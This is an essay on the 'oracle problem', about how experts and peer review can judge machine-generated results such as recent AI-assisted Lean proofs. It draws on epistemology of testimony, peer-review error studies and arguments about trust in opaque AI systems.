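# Expert authority and peer review when machine outputs cannot be verified

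## What is the oracle problem?

The oracle problem is how to decide whether to believe an answer when there is no independent way to check it. An oracle is a source whose answers people use although they cannot check how it reached them. Doctors and engineers are oracles to most of the people who rely on them, but other doctors and engineers can check their work, and much of the public's trust in experts rests on that. Peer review formalizes this checking by having other specialists assess a piece of research, usually before publication. The problem becomes harder when the source is a machine whose answers seem better than any expert's, because experts, like laypeople, must then decide whether to believe answers they cannot check.

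Mathematicians met such a case on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a known estimate. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, instead of a conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified the proof a day later, although no person had read all of it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that Alpöge was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and conceded that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". In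 December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported, citing the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, that still no human fully understood the proof.

Number theorists now have to decide whether to accept the new proof. Most of them already believed the hypothesis, and many published theorems assume it. Anyone who accepts the proof can treat those theorems as established and build on them. Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Nobody had followed the argument from end to end, so most of his confidence must come from what he knows about Lean and the people who work with it.

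### Taking another's word

People often believe something because someone else reports it, and philosophers call such reports testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* contrasts the study of testimony with an older ideal of self-reliance, which John Locke shared. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, later expressed that ideal in its motto, which roughly means "take no one's word for it". No modern scientist fully follows the motto. A biologist who uses a statistical method, for example, has usually not proved the theorems behind it. This is epistemic dependence, which means believing something on grounds that another person has and the believer does not. John Hardwig and other philosophers have argued that it can yield justified belief.

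Philosophers hold two competing views about when such a belief is justified. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that hearers need independent reasons to think the speaker trustworthy. They argue that people would be gullible if they believed speakers without such reasons. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that hearers may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. One argument for this view is that people rarely have the evidence to confirm a speaker's reliability, so the reductionist requirement would leave them knowing very little.

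Neither view carries over easily to a machine. Reductionists require independent reasons for trust, which users of a new machine often lack. Reid justified default trust by claiming that people are generally disposed to be honest, which is not evidence about software. Some philosophers doubt that a machine's output is testimony, since nobody takes responsibility for it as a speaker does for an assertion.

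An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than its audience to judge some subject that its word gives the audience reason to believe. Well before current AI models existed, the philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that computers had become such authorities. He wrote in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) that in a growing number of sciences "there now exist superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and that people therefore had to work out how to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities.

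Humphreys calls this obstacle epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to an agent X at a given moment if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the ones that matter to whether its result deserves belief. This kind of opacity depends on the person and the moment, and study can remove it. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He granted that large scientific collaborations also contain more than any one member understands. But members of a collaboration have at least thought through its various parts, whereas nobody has thought through most of a long computation.

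The Riemann proof shows that the two kinds of opacity can occur in one result. At ten seconds a line, reading its 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or some 24 working years, so a team of two dozen could read it in a year. Reading the proof would not guarantee understanding it, but although it is opaque to everyone at present, it is not obviously beyond human reach. The model that found the proof is opaque in a different way. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) explains that training automatically adjusts a network's weights, which number in the millions in a typical model and the trillions in the largest, and that nobody can readily inspect the finished network to see which patterns it relies on.

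### Older uses of the term

"The oracle problem" is not a settled term in social epistemology. Philosophers in the field use "oracle" loosely for an AI system whose workings nobody can follow, as in the title *Of Opaque Oracles*, and mostly discuss the problem in terms of opacity and trust. For example, Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that opaque AI fits badly with the networks of trust that scientists depend on. The word "oracle" has more exact meanings in other fields.

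In the theory of computation, the term goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1939 imagined a machine that could query an "oracle" at certain steps and receive the correct answer, even when no ordinary machine could compute it. In the usual modern example, the oracle determines whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing's oracle is correct by definition, so mathematicians don't need to ask whether to believe it. They use it to study what else would become computable if such answers were available.

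To test a program, a software tester feeds it an input and must decide whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the textbook method, in which the tester compares the output with an expected result, called the oracle. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too hard to be practical. She had ordinary programs in mind, since people often write a program to find an answer they do not know.

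The standard survey of the field, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and gives it a formal definition. A test oracle D is a partial function from a record of inputs and observed outputs to true or false. It accepts some behaviour, rejects some, and for the rest returns nothing. The survey compares D with a ground truth G, an ideal oracle that is always right and that nobody possesses except in trivial cases. For any recorded behaviour *a*:

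- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever it accepts is in fact correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is in fact correct, it accepts.

An oracle that rejects a program only when it crashes is complete if crashing is always a fault, because it never rejects correct behaviour. But it is badly unsound, because it accepts programs that run without crashing and print the wrong number. Passing many of the checks on expert work likewise proves little, even though failing them is strong evidence that the work is wrong.

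Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317 it was a formal specification of what the program should do, and in 245 testers derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with obvious faults like crashes. Only 56 covered cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to inspect the outputs by hand. The main difficulty in those cases is how much of the person's time this takes.

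Testers have since begun to use large language models, such as Claude, either to write the oracle or to act as the oracle and judge outputs directly. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) argues that a verdict reached this way is only as trustworthy as its justification, whether that is a specification or just the model's own assertion. The review makes this claim on conceptual grounds, without measured error rates, but it seems right, and it applies well beyond software.

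In blockchain engineering, the oracle problem is how to bring outside facts into a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. AI is an awkward remedy because, as *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) notes, a model's outputs can vary between runs, and fully verifying them on the ledger itself is infeasible.

### Opaque processes and uncheckable answers

A process can be opaque even when someone can check its answer, and transparent even when no one can.

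Suppose a machine whose workings nobody understands is asked for the factors of 8,051. Someone who tried the prime numbers in order would fail with 22 of them, from 2 to 79, before reaching 83. Checking the machine's answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051. We can therefore confirm this answer without understanding how the machine found it. The gap in effort between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers get larger. Doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work of a schoolbook multiplication, but it squares the number of candidates this kind of search may have to try.

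The opposite case is a published formula for predicting sea level in the year 2300. Anyone can follow every step, but the prediction can't be checked within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán distinguishes two senses of opacity, one concerning the algorithm as a method and the other concerning people's limited capacity to make knowledge claims about its output. He suggests that in either sense people lack a proper justification for the output. That is too strong as a general claim, since anyone can check the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. His worry applies to outputs that come with no comparable check.

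The bare claim that White wins from a given chess position means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. If Black has about thirty legal replies each time and the game may last twenty more turns, a checker who already knew White's answer to every reply would still face 30²⁰ lines of play, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, though fewer if positions repeat. Playing the position out against the machine would test only one of these lines, so a sceptic who lost would learn little about whether White could beat Black's other replies.

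The important difference between the two examples is that the arithmetic answer came with a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer much easier to check than to find. The certificate was the pair of factors, 83 and 97. If the machine had output only that 8,051 is not prime, the checker would have had to repeat the search. No one knows a general way to produce short certificates for claims like the one about the chess position.

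Some answers fall between these extremes because people can check them, but only with a lot of time or money. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo wrote it in ordinary mathematical language, so specialists can read it, but reading it properly takes months. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models were reporting problems within hours, but such reports don't settle whether the proof is correct. A computer's prediction of a protein's shape is another example, since a laboratory can often determine the shape by experiment if it has the time and money.

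Other answers can be checked only by later observation. For example, a forecast of the climate in 2080 cannot be checked until then, however much money is spent. People can test the forecasting method on past climate, but this gives evidence about the method and does not verify the forecast itself.

People can check some answers only with another machine. The clearest case so far is the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community ran several independent checking programs on it, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That conclusion covers only the proof's steps, so people also had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis. Checking by machine moves the oracle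 problem from the first machine to the second, which is progress only if people have better grounds for relying on the second. They plausibly do when the second is a proof assistant such as Lean, which only checks steps. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, is less hopeful about using AI to check AI, because the checkers would also be opaque and would need their own diagnostic tools and upkeep.

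The last group is answers that nobody can check by any known means. Examples include the chess claim, when the board is crowded, and the claim that a particular patient who died would have lived on a different drug.

How far an answer can be checked may change over time. Computers have worked out every line for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer and stored the results, so machines can now check claims about those positions. Sometimes an answer can't be checked only because someone is withholding the evidence. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered what to do with it.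 For two weeks everyone else could only trust the claim or wait. The physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof in ordinary language was still unpublished, and the physicists said they did "not claim to fully understand" it.

### When a check is worth its cost

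Even an answer that people can check may not be worth checking. Schliesser treats opacity partly as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the cost of surveying the steps that led to it, and a simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, and *c* the cost of the check, delay included. Someone who acts without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. Someone who checks first pays *c* and still suffers the errors that slip through, for an expected loss of *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is worth making when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

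*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a company is about to spend $2 million on a drug programme that will fail if a predicted protein structure is wrong. An experiment costing $60,000 would expose a wrong structure nine times out of ten. If 5% of such predictions are wrong, the check saves 0.05 × $2,000,000 × 0.9 = $90,000 on average, and the company should run it. If 3% are wrong it saves $54,000, and the company should not. The decision turns on whether the error rate is above or below one in thirty. (The formula assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, and that the check never condemns a correct answer. Where false alarms are common, their cost belongs on the right-hand side.)

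People can usually estimate all four quantities for a familiar instrument, but they may not be able to estimate any of them for a new machine.

The most obvious gap is the error rate, because a rate measured on familiar questions may not hold on unfamiliar ones, where a new machine would be most useful. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network built to replace part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test data but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, because its training data included nothing so warm. Users can't simply rely on the machine's stated confidence instead. The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview that Schliesser quotes, complained that AI tools do not rate their confidence accurately.

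The loss from a wrong answer depends on who builds on it and how much. Along with the Yang–Mills claim, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers in fields from computational biology to database management had relied on that limit. To estimate the loss from a mistake in the disproof, someone would need to know what all of those researchers will do next.

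The chance of catching an error depends on the kind of error, and a new machine may make kinds that existing checks do not cover. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. Four weeks later a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. But the computer check could not have caught the mismatch, because Lean does not compare code with prose.

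The amount of work a check takes can be just as uncertain. Certifying the steps of the Riemann proof took a day, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling its ideas to take years. Schliesser expects checking to generally take more work as machines use up the easier problems and move on to ones that fewer people understand.

This ignorance matters little where a check takes almost no effort. With the factors of 8,051, *c* is so small that doing the multiplication makes sense on almost any guess at the other three quantities. The ignorance matters more in the middle grades, where a check takes months or costs millions. Where no check exists, *d* is zero, and the only choice left is whether to use the answer. If a correct answer would bring a benefit *B*, using it makes sense when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pL*. The decision then depends heavily on *p*, and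 since nobody can examine the answer, any estimate of *p* has to come from what people know about its source.

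## What do expert authority and peer review rest on?

People judge most claims by their source, since nobody has the time and training to check more than a few. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked whether beliefs formed this way can be rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, but he had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

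Hardwig considered a cancer researcher, A, who has evidence for some claim, and a layperson, B, who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows A has studied the question for years. Hardwig thought this makes B's belief in the claim rational, even if B could never follow A's evidence. Otherwise, he argued, a large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture as a whole learned more.

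When a layperson, B, relies on an expert, A, B's reasons concern A, and Hardwig denied that they are evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when one more layperson hears that researchers have made it. Hardwig conceded that this depends on what counts as evidence, and learning what an expert believes can make a person more confident. But he needed only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. If B relies on C, who relies on A, and A has no evidence, the whole chain is unsound, even if each step looked sensible.

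Hardwig concluded that laypeople should usually defer to experts. Laypeople can raise objections, but only an expert can judge whether an objection is any good. They can also refuse to defer if they suspect an expert is biased or dishonest. Hardwig noticed that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. A layperson who defers is therefore relying on other experts to do that testing.

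### Knowledge spread across a team

Experts are laypeople about much of their own work. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy light produces a short-lived kind of particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different regions then went through millions of photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated the 47 they were looking for. One group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the analysis. The article was three and a half pages long, and many of its authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

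According to Hardwig, either a member of such a team can know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it. He left readers to choose. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes a later dispute about how large such a group can be. Alexander Bird thinks the whole scientific community depends on its members' work closely enough to be trusted as a unit, while K. Brad Wray thinks only smaller research teams do.

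In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that this kind of trust is at least partly blind. Several philosophers replied that scientists usually have plenty of indirect evidence, such as agreement between separate reports and their colleagues' past success. Boaz Miller defended Hardwig by comparing two scientists who each rely on a different colleague and have the same evidence about that colleague's trustworthiness. The first scientist's colleague has done the experiment properly, but the second's has defective data. Only the first scientist gains knowledge, and their evidence can't explain the difference because it is the same. Miller concluded that part of what justifies the belief must lie with the colleague.

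Miller seems right about knowledge. But someone deciding whom to believe can't use a difference they can't see, so they still have to rely on the indirect evidence.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, discusses a laboratory head who learned that a junior colleague had invented the data behind results she had been presenting. She had stopped looking at his original data after his exciting early findings. Machery thinks scientists can still work together without assuming that their colleagues have good reasons for what they report. They can assume only that their colleagues are able to have good reasons and are trying to, provided they have real indicators of both. Collaboration then depends heavily on how good those indicators are.

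### How a layperson can choose

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what evidence a novice can use to judge between two experts who disagree. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and has good eyesight. Scientists who assess one another can also compare a colleague's opinions with their own. A novice has no opinions worth using for this, and neither would a scientist assessing a machine that outperformed the whole field.

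Suppose two surgeons disagree about whether a patient with back pain needs an operation. Goldman's five sources of evidence would apply as follows:

1. Arguments: the patient may not follow the medicine but can notice whether one surgeon answers the other's objections.
2. Agreement by other experts: the patient can ask more surgeons.
3. Appraisal by people who assess experts, including those who award degrees and professional certificates.
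4. Interests and biases: one surgeon may earn a fee only if the operation goes ahead.
5. Track record: the patient can ask how often each surgeon's earlier advice turned out to be right.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose each surgeon is right four times in five. The first two disagree, so their opinions cancel out and leave even odds. A third surgeon who studies the scans and favours operating makes the odds 4 to 1 that operating is right. If a fourth independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the fourth always repeats what the third says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and adding twenty more surgeons who do the same would not change them.

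Other philosophers have proposed similar lists of criteria. Elizabeth Anderson's puts more weight on credentials, and a Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) includes her criteria. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use such criteria and that they are the appropriate ones, but objects that using them well takes expertise.

A novice who watches two experts argue can easily mistake skill in debate for knowledge, and an industry spokesman may have had more practice at debating than a scientist. People on both sides often have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to the campaign against climate science. Financial interests are also hard to compare, because many honest scientists depend on grants and all of them benefit from prestige.

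Outsiders find it even harder to judge whether experts reached their views independently. A biologist reasonably accepts the theory of evolution partly on other people's word. To tell this deference from groupthink, an outsider would have to know how much biologists ought to rely on each other's findings, which varies between specialties.

Levy points out that even track records, which seem more promising, can show that an expert does a job well without showing that the job was needed. If a car brakes well after a mechanic replaces the pads, the mechanic is good at fitting pads, but the old ones may still have been fine. Similarly, a patient who recovers after back surgery might have recovered without it.

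Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend trust they already have but don't justify that trust. People who trust the major universities will trust the experts employed there, while those who start by trusting unreliable institutions can extend their trust just as carefully and end up with worse beliefs. He would rather change the environment in which people choose their sources, so that reliable ones are easier to find than charlatans.

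Levy's argument is convincing for long-running disputes, where capable people have often worked to make both sides look credible, but it is weaker elsewhere. He acknowledges that disputes tend not to last when a record is public and easy to understand, so the ones that remain are a poor sample for judging how often the criteria work. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can check the sky on the day, and nobody now has to choose between rival schools of eclipse prediction.

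When outcomes are not easy to observe, novices have to rely on what experts think of each other. Degrees, publications and scientific consensus all depend on specialists having assessed the work, and peer review is the most formal version of that assessment.

### What a referee receives and checks

An author sends a journal a manuscript with figures, references, usually some supplementary material, and declarations of funding, conflicts of interest and any ethical approval. An editor rejects many submissions without sending them out for review. For the rest, the editor typically asks two or three specialists, the referees, for written reports within a few weeks. Referees are usually unpaid and anonymous, and in some fields the journal also hides the authors' names from them.

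The referees judge whether the design suits the question, the statistical methods are appropriate, the conclusions follow from the reported results and the work is new. Each recommends accepting, revising or rejecting the paper, and the editor decides. If the editor asks for revisions, the authors answer the reports point by point, and the referees may then see the new version.

Most of the evidence behind a paper stays in the authors' laboratory. Public Health Post's *Trust and Verify* acknowledges that reviewers concentrate on the design and interpretation of a study and "have no easy way to judge the authenticity of findings". Reviewers normally accept without checking that the measurements took place, that the raw data match the tables, that nobody left out inconvenient results and that the software did what the methods section describes.

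Mathematics is an exception, because a conventional proof is the evidence and the referee has all of it. Even there, a referee may check the new and difficult steps closely and take the routine ones on trust.

Referees do not usually run an author's code either. Ana Trisovic and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, tried to run more than 9,000 code files that researchers had deposited alongside their publications and data. On the first attempt, 74% failed to finish without an error. This suggests that few people had tried to run the code on another computer. It doesn't show that the published results were wrong, because many failures had minor causes such as a missing software package. Some journals now routinely run authors' code. Since 2019, for example, the American Economic Association has employed a data editor whose team tries to reproduce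 authors' results before publication.

### How much referees catch

Journals have tested referees by planting errors in manuscripts. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied (*Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, 1998). The median reviewer found two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found.

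*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Sara Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. After the first paper, one group of reviewers had a day of face-to-face training, another received a self-teaching package and a third had no training. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made only a slight difference. The reviewers knew they were in a study and that the papers would not be published, which may have affected how hard they worked.

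These trials give a rough value for *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. In the first paper of the larger trial, a single reviewer caught about 29% of the major errors. If three reviewers each independently had that chance of catching a given error, at least one would catch it about 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64). The true figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. All the planted errors were visible in the manuscript, but for invented data that look plausible, *d* may be close to zero.

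A more recent study suggests that access to raw data makes fabrication much easier to detect. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 for *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials* (2021). For 153 of them he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 67 (44%) contained false data, such as blocks of numbers copied from one set of patients to another. Among the 373 trials without spreadsheets, he identified false data in only six (2%). The comparison exaggerates the effect, because he sometimes asked for a spreadsheet when he was already suspicious, and he made the judgements himself. But the gap is so large that ordinary review must be missing a lot of fabrication.

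Another kind of experiment measures whether reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Because most submissions are rejected, committees will often agree by chance. Even two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on only 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

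The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, before language models were writing many reviews. The committees disagreed on 23%, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the first experiment, followed its papers for seven years and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

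The committees in the NeurIPS experiments were choosing the most interesting papers for a limited number of places, and two competent reviewers can agree that a paper is correct but disagree about whether it is interesting. The figures therefore show that acceptance is a noisy sign of merit, but they are not error rates and provide little evidence of how often reviewers let false claims through.

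### A recent custom

Science managed for a long time with much less refereeing, which makes it less surprising that it works as well as it does even if referees catch only a minority of the errors in front of them. Henry Oldenburg chose what to print when he founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, and the Royal Society only began to collect written referees' reports regularly in the 1830s. Godlee's *Making Reviewers Visible* dates the system of prepublication review in biomedical science to after the Second World War.

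Many scientists once did not expect journals to send their papers to referees. In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor consulted a referee, who found a mistake. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the paper to specialists before it was printed, and withdrew it. He later found that the argument was wrong and published a corrected version elsewhere.

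*Nature* published James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA in 1953 without sending it to referees. Its editors often relied on their own judgement or on a recommendation from someone they knew, and the journal made refereeing mandatory only in 1973. Melinda Baldwin, a historian of science, links the rising status of peer review in the United States to politics in the 1970s. Members of Congress were questioning how the government spent its research money, and scientists presented peer review as the proper way to hold research accountable. Baldwin argues that the public came to see peer review as a guarantee of good science partly because scientists needed to defend their independence.

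Before and after these changes, scientists also checked published work by arguing about it, trying to repeat it and building on it. If a physicist uses a wrong published value in a new experiment, the experiment may fail. Such checking is slow and uneven, and it misses results that nobody uses, but it can reveal mistakes that a referee could not find with a manuscript and a few hours.

### What criticism needs in order to work

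Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, gave an influential account of why such criticism matters in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people often do not notice their own. A researcher who assumes that a drug acts the same way in men and women may see nothing wrong with testing it only on men. Colleagues with other assumptions are more likely to object. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which are more objective the better they meet four conditions.

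The first condition is that there are public venues for criticism, and that the community values criticism about as much as original research. The second is uptake, which means that people respond to criticism and the community's beliefs change over time because of it. The third is shared standards that critics can appeal to, so that an objection is more than a statement of taste. The last is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Everyone capable of contributing gets a hearing, and no view should prevail just because its supporters have political or economic power. The equality is "tempered" because people still differ in what they know, and a specialist's objection may deserve more attention than a beginner's.

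Journal peer review only partly meets these conditions. Authors have to respond to their referees, which is a form of uptake, and many journals publish standards for reporting. But most reports remain confidential, so readers never learn what the referees doubted. Journals also give much less space and prestige to critical comments than to new findings.

Reviewers do not treat authors equally either. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known junior colleague. Among reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript named only the junior author, 48% when it named no one, and 23% when it named only Smith. It is reasonable to give an expert's word more weight when the evidence isn't available, but these reviewers all had the same text and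 were supposed to be assessing that.

A common worry about Longino's account is that it may concede too much to people who manufacture doubt. Climate scientists could spend their whole careers answering objections they have already answered. One reply is that the uptake requirement applies to critics too, so a critic who ignores every answer loses the claim to another hearing. That seems reasonable, but someone has to decide whether the answer was adequate, and that usually takes an expert. Longino's conditions also require people who understand a claim well enough to criticise it. A community with excellent venues and standards could still have nothing useful to say about an argument that none of its members could follow.

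### Verification and accountability

Some parts of peer review produce evidence about the claim, and others produce evidence about the person making it. This is Hardwig's distinction between A's reasons and B's. A referee who finds an error in a proof, recalculates a statistic or notices that a conclusion goes beyond the results is verifying the claim, and so is a data editor who reruns the code. They could do all of this without knowing who wrote the manuscript.

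Authors are accountable for their papers. Journals name the authors, require them to declare their interests and expect them to answer questions. Journals can also ask for records, publish corrections and retract papers, and a university can dismiss a researcher for fraud. These measures give researchers a reason to be careful, which gives readers some reason to believe reports that nobody has checked.

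In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19, which linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial within days. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company whose chief executive was one of the study's four authors. Referees had judged the analysis without seeing the patient records. After outside researchers pointed out implausible figures, the other three authors commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data. The three retracted the paper less than two weeks after it had appeared. They were responsible for the claim and could not support it when asked, which was enough reason to retract it without proof that the records were false.

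An editor who requests raw data can analyse them to verify a paper, as Carlisle did, but the request can also be informative when no data arrive. *No raw data, no science* (2020) describes how Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, requested raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them to review. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Some authors may have had innocent reasons, such as poor record-keeping or a quicker route to another journal. But when an author will not produce the data, the editor still learns something about how far to rely on that author's word.

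Accountability depends on enforcement. Miller and Freiman report that Hardwig argued in 1991 that sanctions for scientific fraud were often absent or ineffective, so they could not explain why most researchers are trustworthy. He may have underestimated the effect of reputation, which can suffer without any formal penalty. Sanctions also work best against people who know they are cheating or cutting corners. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes, and fear of sanctions cannot help an author make an answer more reliable if the author has no way to tell whether it is right.

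## Must someone answer for a machine's claims, or is reliability enough?

Readers can hold a human author responsible for a claim that they cannot check themselves, but they cannot do this to a machine. Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argued in 2023 that this leaves a gap in the standard account of how scientists depend on one another. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists who work together have to depend on work they cannot check. They can do this responsibly only if they trust the people who did the work, and merely relying on them is not enough.
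2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards agents whom others can hold responsible.
3. A scientist may use an instrument without understanding it, provided that some trustworthy person does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results, including the people who built it.
5. So the standard account does not cover science that depends on such systems.

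Koskinen grants that opaque systems are very useful, and she does not tell scientists to stop using them. She concludes that there is a gap in the theory, because philosophers who accept the first three premises, as she does, cannot explain why using these systems is acceptable.

### Trust and reliance

The first two premises draw on the distinction between reliance and trust that the philosopher Annette Baier made in 1986. People are disappointed when something they rely on fails, but they may be betrayed when someone they trust fails them. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, a neighbour who relied on him in this way would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because Kant had promised nothing.

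Koskinen gives several reasons why scientists need more than reliance. A researcher who shares unpublished results has to believe that colleagues will not steal them. Scientists also inherit their colleagues' value judgements, such as how much evidence of harm a toxicologist should want before calling a chemical dangerous. And checks like peer review help only if the people doing them are honest. Machery, who thinks scientists can make do with good indicators of their colleagues' ability and effort, would presumably reject the premise that they need more than reliance. But most philosophers who write about scientific collaboration accept some version of it.

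Philosophers disagree about how much trust involves. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) compares two views. On Baier's view, trusting people means depending on their goodwill. On Katherine Hawley's less demanding view, it means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Airline passengers can trust a pilot in Hawley's sense even if the pilot has no particular feelings about them, because anyone who takes the job commits to landing safely. A neural network has neither goodwill nor commitments, so it cannot be trusted in either sense.

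Some philosophers point out that people can have a trusting attitude towards objects, as climbers do towards a rope. Koskinen doesn't deny this, but she thinks a scientist's feelings about an instrument matter less than whether the scientist has good reasons to rely on it. With ordinary instruments, those reasons lead back to people. Someone who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts the engineers, who know why it stays up.

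The builders of a neural network are in a worse position. Koskinen describes a small, round, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they photographed a scene containing the patch, image classifiers labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. Developers can guard against the patch now that they know about it, but why it works is still not entirely clear.

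Humphreys defines essential opacity relative to a particular person, so someone else might still understand the process. Boge and Paul Grünke add a further grade, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one can fully know. Koskinen's argument needs something close to fundamental opacity, because if even one person understood the system, everyone else could trust that person. Researchers may yet learn to read neural networks much better, but until they do, the fourth premise holds in practice, even if it turns out to be false in principle.

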